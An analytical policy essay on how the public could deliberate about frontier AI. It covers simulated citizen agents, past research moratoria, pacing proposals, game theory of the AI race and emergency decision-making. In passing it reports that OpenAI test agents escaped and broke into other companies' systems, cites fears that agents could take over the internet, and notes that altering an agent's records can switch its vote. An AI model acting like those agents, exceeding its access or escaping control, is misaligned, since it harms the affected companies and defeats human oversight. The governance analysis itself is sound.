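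Anyone able to alter an agent's records could also change its vote without modifying the model. Jang and colleagues gave agents an argument against their own position and varied its supposed source. When they labelled it as something the agent itself had said earlier, between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides.

Luo and colleagues say that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. For a decision about a developer, the same rule should cover the choice of models, the interview questions and the records. An independent operator could exclude the developer's own model and assign the others at random, so that weaker models don't systematically represent any one group of citizens. The operator would also have to fix the number of runs in advance, so that the developer couldn't repeat the exercise until the agents approved.

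Independence reduces privacy, because the operator would hold a detailed file on each person's political views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) avoids collecting such files by building agents from politicians' public behaviour. But those agents represent elected politicians, and they cannot predict what the nurse thinks about a model that her representative has never discussed.

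## Slowing AI development so that the public can decide

If public deliberation is too slow for a decision, somebody could delay the decision until the public has finished deliberating. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that nobody can do this with AI. Governments have done it with other technologies at least twice, stopping contested work while ordinary people considered whether it should continue.

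### Genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms and usually grow the result in bacteria. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous this was. The Cambridge city council held two packed hearings, and at the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4, so safer work could continue. The council called it a "good faith" moratorium, which suggests that the council relied on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to comply. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

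The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had started among scientists, and he doubted he could find any without a settled view. Instead, he picked fewer than ten residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and two doctors. He chose them himself rather than by lot. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees.

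According to Cambridge Day, members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury. In December, they agreed that the research should go ahead under extra conditions. On 7 February 1977, seven months after the moratorium vote, the council adopted their proposals 9–0. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had first tried and failed to ban the research completely.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use specially weakened bacteria and told institutions to monitor whether organisms were surviving in laboratory workers. It banned more hazardous experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close their laboratory.

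Councillor Barbara Ackerman thought the city could not have stopped the research anyway. She said that scientists shut out of their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

### Two nuclear reactors in South Korea

The Korean deliberative poll that six AI models failed to reproduce took place while construction of two nuclear reactors was paused. President Moon Jae-in, who took office in May 2017, wanted to phase out nuclear power, but the reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were almost 30% complete, and the builders had spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) on them. Moon ordered the pause so that citizens could consider whether to finish them.

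The order had a somewhat indirect legal basis. The cabinet made a decision, the energy ministry wrote to the builder, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), and KHNP's board voted in July to suspend work for three months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KHNP tries to avoid legal woes* reports that the company first consulted two law firms. One thought a temporary suspension was reasonable, and the other said a state-owned company should follow a cabinet order. Union workers stopped seven of the 13 directors from entering the building, so the board met in a hotel the next day, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction of two Korean reactors put on hold*. The union then applied for an injunction. The halt was incomplete, because KHNP expected to finish the foundations for safety reasons.

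The organisers surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were willing to take part and drew 500 of them by lottery. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, 471 completed the process. Between 13 September and 15 October, they studied a 70-page book and 11 online lectures, put questions to experts and spent three days together. They voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors, although 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run.

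The vote wasn't legally binding, but Moon had promised to follow the result "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). He accepted it within days, though it went against his own campaign pledge. Builders were due to restart work by the end of November.

Citizens therefore reached a judgment within about four months of Moon's order, whereas Snohomish County took about a year with a tenth as many people. But participants complained that an hour was too short for a discussion among nine or ten people, and outside critics thought the organisers had rushed the materials. Some also said that halting construction beforehand pressured participants to reject the reactors, though the participants did not do so.

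### What made these pauses possible

In each case, one public authority had power over the site. Cambridge could regulate laboratories within its boundaries, and the Korean state owned the builder. Officials had to deal with only one or two institutions, which could not easily move the work elsewhere. Both pauses also had a fixed term and covered a specific activity, so their opponents knew roughly what they would lose.

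KHNP had no rival that could finish Shin-Kori 5 first, but Cambridge's biologists paused even though rivals in other cities could carry on. Competition therefore does not by itself rule out a short pause.

Frontier AI is a harder case mainly because developers compete across several countries and no authority governs them all. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has stopped training a model as easily as they can tell whether a building site is idle. And many people in the industry and government believe a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

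Those differences matter less when the question is whether one company may release one model in one country. The US government restricted Fable 5 for 18 days. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. Officials didn't use either delay to consult the public, but they could have. Premise 3 is therefore false for some important decisions. It is much more plausible for the general speed of AI development, because a government can't slow development in other countries by writing to a company at home.

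### Calls to slow down

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

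Such a ban would remove the timing problem, because developers would have to wait for the public to decide, however long that took. But the statement does not define buy-in. A poll, a referendum and an assembly might produce three different results, and developers would press for the method most likely to result in approval.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for less in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They do not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter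 Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he knew "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with someone neutral checking that everybody does. OpenAI helped word the petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that companies should slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And he feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

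1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

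Amodei wanted slower progress rather than a halt. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted the time mainly for safety research and mentioned "public deliberations" as a further benefit, but none of the three steps involved consulting the public. A year or two would be enough for an assembly, even one as slow as Snohomish's, but slower development will not give citizens any more say unless someone commissions a deliberation.

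Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had a stake in this, as Berkowitz points out, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Trump was less receptive. When asked the next day whether the industry should slow down, he said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

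Critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself.

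A company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down together, because its rivals find it harder to catch up. Amodei may still be right about the danger, and he was also inviting outsiders to report on his own company. But this competitive benefit is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how much to slow down or when the slowdown should end. Those decisions depend on how much risk people will accept in return for AI's benefits, which public deliberation could help to determine.

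### What had happened by December 2026

The first of Amodei's three steps had made the most progress. On 18 September, Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. On 15 October, Anthropic said that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access.

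The second step had produced a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of this limits how fast they develop AI, and the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI launched a new set of products the same day.

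On the third step, the White House had agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop a misunderstanding from getting worse, but neither country can use it to check how fast the other is developing AI.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but conceded that a leading company speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low to justify being in the race. As of early December, the speed limit was still a proposal.

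### A race or a stag hunt

AI companies keep racing even though their leaders say they want to slow down. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore, a political theorist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, disagree in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

Landemore and Tang describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials excuse the first race by saying that China will win the second if they slow down. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the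 stag, so they leave only if they expect someone else to. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

Suppose two developers must each choose between pacing and racing. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
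| Developer paces | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 3 |

If the developer thinks its rival will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so pacing is rational only if p is at least 75%. A developer that puts the probability at 60% expects 2.4 from pacing, so it races, although it would prefer both of them to pace. If inspectors then convince it that the probability is 80%, pacing is worth 3.2 and it slows down without anyone forcing it to. Developers also need less trust if they value a safe outcome more. For example, if mutual pacing were worth 6, a probability of 50% would be enough.

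Now suppose that racing while the rival paces is worth 5 instead of 3, because a developer without competition can pull far ahead. Racing then beats pacing by 5 to 4 if the rival paces and by 3 to 0 if the rival races. Racing is better whatever p is, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Perfect inspection would not help by itself, because a developer who knew that the rival had slowed down would still do better by racing. Both developers therefore race and get 3 each, although they would each get 4 if both paced.

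To escape, the developers would need to make racing alone less attractive. A penalty of 2 for breaking an agreement would reduce the 5 to 3 and restore the stag hunt. Inspection can also help if the contest continues for many rounds, because a developer that is caught racing loses its rival's cooperation. It gets 5 in the first round and 3 in each later one, so after three rounds it has 11, compared with the 12 it would have had by pacing for 4 a round. This works only if developers don't know which round will be the last and no single round decides the whole contest, which people who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly fear could happen.

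Axios bases its comparison on the risk that a company that slows down alone will be defeated. But a developer that slows down alone gets 0 in both versions of the game, so this risk doesn't show which one a company is playing. That depends on whether the company would still race if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down.

### Which game the United States and China are playing

If "whoever wins AI wins," as Trump said, then AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, because a lead is worth having even if the other side slows down. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth less than Trump suggests, because it could end in a disaster that ruins the leader too.

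The answer depends partly on how likely a government thinks such a disaster is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability q. Its average value is then 5(1 − q), which falls below 4, the value of mutual pacing, once q exceeds 20%. A government that puts the risk at 5% therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 40% faces a stag hunt. If Washington put the risk at 5% and Beijing put it at 40%, Beijing would expect Washington to race and would have to race as well.

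Evidence about the danger could therefore matter as much as evidence about the rival. If a serious accident persuaded both governments that the risk was above one in five, verification might be enough to make them slow down. Public deliberation might also influence a government's view of the risk, though much more easily in a democracy.

China might also gain less than the United States from a mutual slowdown, which would keep the United States in the lead. Amodei wants Washington to maintain its limits on chip exports to China while it seeks an agreement. If Beijing values a mutual slowdown at only 2.5, it will prefer to race for a payoff of 3, even if it trusts the Americans completely. Beijing might need something in return for slowing down, such as access to more chips, and Amodei would probably object to that.

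The two governments could try smaller agreements first. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks it would be easiest to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and harder to agree on testing models before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. In his view, slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If he is right, racing alone is worth much less than 5. But it is harder to measure how fast a program is improving than to count missiles from the air.

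The race between American companies is easier to stop than the race with China, because the companies share a government that could punish cheating. A law could turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even if relations with China did not change. But the government is reluctant to pass one because it fears China, so the two races are connected in the way Landemore and Tang describe.

### A citizens' assembly as a witness

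Landemore and Tang think developers need both someone to verify the facts and a witness whom every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could report whether a company is keeping to its pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust them, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

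An incident in November supports their doubts about evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

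That motive is reasonable, and it makes verification difficult in any race. The details that would convince a rival that a company has slowed down may also show the rival how to speed up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a solution, since they can see the secrets and publish only their conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluators.

An assembly could add to that trust. Its members would have no careers in AI or contracts with the companies, and a lottery would make it hard for anyone to choose them for their opinions. Sullivan appointed laypeople in Cambridge partly because he did not want researchers to control experiments in which they had an interest.

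However, Cambridge's board examined laboratories in its own city, under rules that the city could enforce. A world assembly would depend on technical evaluators to tell it whether a data centre was carrying out a forbidden training run, and it would miss anything a company hid from them. Members might have to keep secrets from the public they were meant to represent. Governments could also pressure members who are their own citizens, so the United States and China might each doubt the independence of members from the other country.

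An assembly is probably better suited to judging than to inspecting. It could decide in advance what evidence should count as proof that a company is pacing, question evaluators in private about whether they had seen enough, and say when the conditions for ending a slowdown had been met. The assembly would not have to be fast, because only the inspectors would need to work continuously. But if developers are playing the version of the game in which racing alone has a payoff of 5, they won't slow down even if everyone believes the witness.

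### What delay costs

The Korean pause cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), or about 6% of what the builders had already spent. Slowing the whole AI industry would cost far more. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a long pause could hurt AI companies and many people's savings. Politicians would face pressure to end the pause early.

People could also die because of a delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a new model would save 1,000 lives a month, delaying it by three months would result in 3,000 deaths that it could have prevented. If the delay also made a disaster that would kill a million people less likely, it would have to lower the probability of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage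 points to save more lives than it lost, on average. Nobody knows well how many lives a model would save or how much a delay would reduce the risk, and people who are ill may weigh the two differently from people who are not.

These harms depend on what is delayed. Cambridge stopped only the more hazardous experiments, and patients could still benefit from other research. A government could likewise delay the release of a model with a dangerous new ability while companies kept selling existing models, and doctors would keep the tools they had. The government could also give hospitals early access to the new model if they could keep it secure. A general slowdown would be harder to target, because researchers do not know beforehand which advances will lead to cures and which to weapons.

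For a single release, a government could follow the Korean example closely, with a three-month limit, a panel chosen by lottery and a promise to accept the result. The developer would lose a few months, which is a long time when Anthropic launches a flagship about every ten weeks, but its competitors could face the same rule with their next models. The government would also need to say beforehand what happens if the panel misses its deadline. In Korea, KHNP's board planned to meet again in that case and reconsider the suspension. Letting a developer release its model after the deadline would give it a reason to obstruct the panel, while making it wait would give opponents of the release the same reason.

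## Quick consultation first, slower assemblies later

Whether organisers speed up deliberation or governments slow down AI, someone has to guess how much time there will be before a decision is made. A twelve-month assembly is no use if the decision is made in the eleventh month. Another strategy is to publish a rough answer early and improve it for as long as time allows. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an anytime algorithm because it has a usable answer whenever someone stops it.

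Landemore proposed a plan of this kind in August 2026. If there were a few years available, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible and finish with a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be that much time, she would start with an online consultation and treat its result as provisional.

### Landemore's three stages

AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million, so the companies could ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in the same week. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft "constitution" for AI within months. Separate results for each region would show where people disagree. For example, Western respondents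 might put more weight on privacy and precaution, and African and Indian respondents on development and control over their own data.

People would then deliberate online in real time, with the help of AI facilitators. They would test the draft, replace recommendations that did not hold up, and correct the AI's reasons or add their own. Gardels says in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that Engaged California, a state-run platform, is already doing something similar on AI's effects on work and society.

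Finally, countries would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. The results would go to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene this assembly so that the companies do not control the process.

| Stage | Time | What it adds | What is left if time then runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
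| AI-led consultation | Months | Speed and reach | A short draft of what many AI users want, untested by discussion |
| Online deliberation | Longer, but still meant to be quick | People hear one another's reasons and correct the AI | A fuller text with human reasons behind it, but no official standing |
| Assemblies and referendums | Several years | Members chosen by lottery, public funding and votes | A text with wide public approval, though still not law |

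Like Anthropic's interviews with its users, the consultation would collect opinions rather than let people deliberate. If the window closed after a few months, the public would have given its opinion with little chance to reconsider it.

The global assembly is a long way off. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing community assemblies in September. The UN now has an AI forum open to all countries, but the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies disagree about which safeguards are needed and who should set them.

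### Whether the early draft would harden

An early draft influences later discussion even if everyone calls it provisional. People in the online deliberation would probably discuss the topics in the draft and might never raise one it left out. Companies might train models on it and campaigners might quote it, which would give both a reason to resist changes.

Landemore replies that the slower stages would take over before the draft became hard to change. That depends on whether they start in time and on the rule for changing the text. Suppose the global assembly needs 80% support to act, as the Snohomish assembly did, and 60% of its members dislike a clause in the draft. The clause stays if removing it requires 80% support, but is cut if keeping it requires 80%.

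An expiry date would have the second effect. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, a rival proposal in Tech Policy Press, would have a representative council select three AI constitutions that stay in place for two years. But if Landemore's draft expired before an assembly met, nothing would be in place. It would be safer to keep the draft until an assembly meets and then require fresh support for each clause. Before showing members the draft, organisers could also ask them to list the issues that matter to them.

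### Whether AI companies should run the consultation

A company might be willing to ask the public how its chatbot should discuss politics but not whether it should build its next model. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* complains that developers set the agenda when they consult the public and are not bound by the answers. It also criticises the consultations' narrow samples and digital-only formats. Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, replied to Landemore that her plan "falls far short of a solution", and objected to asking the companies themselves to create democratic constitutions.

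Landemore accepts that AI summaries can be biased and that a few companies would control the models. She turns to the companies because no government can reach as many people or is moving fast enough. The best defence of her plan is that the companies could provide the reach without controlling the consultation, as a postal service delivers ballot papers without counting them. An independent body could write the questions, store the answers and choose which models summarise them.

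Independence would not help people who do not use chatbots. If nobody used more than one of the three services, they would reach about 2.9 billion of the world's more than eight billion people. Many people use two or three, so the consultation would miss well over five billion.

Landemore concedes that this limits the draft's legitimacy but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women. Later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion, though American women won a national right to vote only in 1920, more than 130 years after the constitution took effect. An unfair start need not discredit a constitution forever, but the people it leaves out may live under it for a long time before they get a say. Landemore's plan at least schedules the correction. If time ran out after the consultation, however, those five billion people would never be included.

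Recent attempts to write constitutions with public input are closer precedents. Landemore (2023) listed several, including Iceland's and Chile's, and acknowledged that not all had succeeded. In 2012, about two-thirds of Icelandic voters supported using a draft written with online public input as the basis for a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it. In 2022, 62% of Chilean voters rejected a draft from an elected convention. An AI constitution could fail because people with power ignore it or because the wider public dislikes it.

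### Whether a text without legal force would matter

Landemore expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments and campaigners invoke it, and states that violate it damage their reputations. She admits that many states still violate it daily.

The Declaration gained authority partly because governments turned its principles into binding treaties. The two main ones did not take effect until 1976, 28 years after the Declaration was adopted. Amodei expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two, so a similar delay would be far too long. Governments also voted for the Declaration themselves, whereas a text written by the public would need a government or company to adopt it.

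A developer in a race would be tempted to ignore the text if that gave it a lead. Landemore says defectors could lose access to joint safety research, favourable arrangements for chips and computing power, and diplomatic credibility. Losing chips would hurt, but a government would have to withhold them, and the US government has mostly pushed against slowing down. Austin (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that, before the White House accord of September 2026, President Trump warned that any developer trying to slow down could face "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". A company could therefore be punished more for obeying a clause about slowing down than for breaking it.

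Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Officials already have a fair idea of what the public wants, so a global consultation that produced the same answer might not change much.

A dispute over military use showed that contracts could restrain powerful institutions. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government then designated the company a supply chain risk. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* attributes these limits to Anthropic's contracts, not to the constitution it had published for Claude. That constitution does not cover military use, so the dispute did not directly test a public text. But it suggests that the wording of such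 a text would matter more if contracts included it.

The best argument for a text without legal force is that it gives people something specific to agree on. If AI development is a stag hunt, in which each developer would slow down if it expected the others to, the text could give developers a shared idea of what counts as keeping to the agreed pace. It would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by going faster whatever the others do.

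### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes the general difficulty with timing as the "dilemma of control", also known as the Collingridge dilemma. At first, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and once the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

The Collingridge dilemma is an argument both against waiting for a perfect assembly and against writing an AI constitution now. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because developers change the technology quickly, outsiders cannot see how it works, and it spreads across many industries. Waiting also doesn't keep the question open, since, as Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, a few private firms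 are already writing the rules by which AI will shape public life.

Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge responded to this problem by seeking decisions that people could correct, rather than by trying to predict better. He advised keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones.

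A simple calculation shows when an early but correctable rule is better than waiting. Suppose a rule made today has a probability e of being wrong, and correcting it in a year would cost c, including the harm it did in the meantime. Waiting a year would reveal the right rule, but imposing it on an established technology would then cost k. Deciding now is better on average if:

e × c < k

If there is a 40% chance that the rule is wrong, correcting it would cost 5 and waiting would cost 4, deciding now is better because its expected cost is 2. If correcting the rule would cost 15, perhaps because every hospital would have to replace its software again, deciding now has an expected cost of 6 and waiting is better. For a dangerous model's published weights, the cost of correction is enormous because nobody can recall them. A temporary ban on publishing them could therefore be worthwhile even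 if it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. The calculation optimistically assumes that a year's experience reveals the right rule and that the authority then adopts it.

The dilemma is more severe for some risks than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks. Regulators did well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, and with complicated systems such as civil aviation, where a limited number of competent operators could build in precautions. They had more trouble with loosely defined technologies and with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation.

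An AI model that breaks into computers exploits software flaws that engineers understand, and only a few companies train the most capable models. Nobody knows nearly as much about how AI will affect friendship or people's sense of purpose. An early public judgment about cyberattacks is therefore less likely to need revision than one about friendship.

According to the same work, regulators often acted late. For example, they cut car pollution only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. That was tolerable because the damage was mostly gradual. Acting late would be much worse if a single AI release could do irreversible harm.

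### Whether democracy can go faster

Theorists of social acceleration doubt that faster procedures can solve the problem. The political theorist William Scheuerman and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa argue that technology and the economy keep speeding up, while democracy still needs time for people to deliberate and reconcile their interests. Zantvoort summarises Rosa as saying that deliberative democracy is now too slow to steer such rapid change. Scheuerman, quoted in IPS Journal's *Welcome to high-speed democracy*, describes liberal democracy as "reasoned, deliberative and reflective", and therefore dependent on time passing slowly.

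This argument is a serious problem for proposals to speed up deliberation with AI, because AI also speeds up its own development. If AI halves both the time an assembly needs and the time between new models, the assembly still finishes as many models behind as before. Landemore's consultation might take only months, but by then newer models could have surpassed the abilities it covered.

Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, thinks these theorists confuse speed with a lack of control. A government can regulate fast-moving investment within its borders but may struggle with slow trends such as an ageing population or global warming. The 18-day restriction on Fable 5 supports Saward, since the government acted very quickly on a fast-moving technology. But officials didn't consult the public, so the restriction is stronger evidence that states can act quickly than that public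 deliberation can.

Saward adds that politicians can influence the pace of events and that people can design democracies in many ways, some better suited to fast change. The evidence for a general crisis is also thin. In *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on how acceleration affects democratic problem-solving, van Kersbergen says acceleration theory "lacks causal and empirical precision". The theory gives a reason to expect deliberation to lag behind, but an organiser cannot use it to work out whether six weeks is long enough to consider a particular rule.

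DemocracyNext accepts that deliberation takes time and suggests that it may slow things down "just enough" for decisions to be legitimate and to take safety into account. Somebody with authority over the decision would still have to make the developer wait.

### Building the decision tools first

Others would put more effort into tools for collective decisions now, before AI gains its most dangerous abilities. Buterin's call to advance protective technologies ahead of harmful ones is a broad version of this view. A tested platform with trained staff and public trust would save time whenever a dangerous model appeared. Its builders would not have to know what the danger would be, which avoids the problem of ignorance that Collingridge saw in early decisions. They also would not need rival companies or countries to agree.

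Gardels thinks disruptive technologies also provide the means to rebuild agreement. He quotes the writer Macario Schettino, who points out that the printing press spread angry pamphlets during the Reformation and later produced the encyclopedias of the Enlightenment. But Schettino counts 131 years from the start of the Reformation to the peace that settled it. If AI disrupts society within a few years, people would have to use it to rebuild agreement much faster than they did with printing.

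Some tools are already used in politics. In Japan, people can describe a problem to a chatbot run by the party Team Mirai. The chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. If enough people support the proposal, the party's lawmakers may submit it to parliament. Team Mirai won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026 with almost 7% of the vote, according to Existential Hope's *Supercooperation*. By standing for election, the party gave its tool a route into lawmaking that a consultation website lacks.

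Without such a route, better tools may go unused. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for giving randomly chosen citizens a role. Three years later, Landemore wrote that "the will to use it" was missing, rather than proof that public input could work. It is also hard to get the tools far ahead of the dangers when both rely on the same models. A developer that improves its model to run better discussions may also make it better at hacking.

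### When each strategy is better

| Strategy | Better when | Worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a full deliberation | The remit is narrow and most of the delay is administrative | People need a long time to learn or to reconcile their interests |
| Slow the AI decision | One authority controls it and delay costs little | Rivals beyond that authority's reach would carry on |
| Publish an early draft and revise it | Nobody knows how long the window is, and mistakes are cheap to correct | The first decision is irreversible |
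| Wait for a full assembly | The window is long, or an early mistake would be costly to correct | The technology is quickly becoming entrenched |
| Build decision tools first | The danger is some way off and an authority has agreed to use the tools | The decision is due soon |

A government can combine these strategies. Suppose it has to decide whether developers may publish the weights of models that can break into computer systems. An early rule allowing publication would be dangerous, because a later assembly could change the rule but not recall the weights. The government could instead ban publication for six months while an assembly considered the question. For a rule about how chatbots discuss elections, it could start with a quick consultation and let an assembly rewrite the rule a year later, since developers can change a chatbot's instructions in a day.

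## Public deliberation in emergencies

Even a quick public consultation takes weeks, and some decisions can't wait that long. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When a company discovers something like that, somebody has to decide within hours what to shut down.

Theorists have argued about emergency decisions for a century, usually with wars, terrorist attacks and financial crashes in mind. Most accept that a few officials have to act first. They disagree about how much others can decide beforehand and how soon the officials should need permission to continue.

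### Why leaders act alone in a crisis

The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave the most extreme answer. His *Political Theology*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* dates to 1922, opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant a danger so severe that the state suspends its ordinary law to survive. Schmitt argued that general rules work only in normal conditions, and that nobody can list in advance what an extreme emergency will involve or what it will take to end it. He concluded that somebody has to decide, without a rule that dictates the answer, whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, and that a constitution can at most name that person.

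Schmitt went on to support the Nazi regime. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule leave out much of his philosophy but keep his claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. They describe a dilemma. Before a crisis, legislators don't know whom an emergency law would help or hurt. That might make them impartial, but it also gives no party much reason to push for the law. Once the crisis begins, a legislature has too many members and procedures to manage it.

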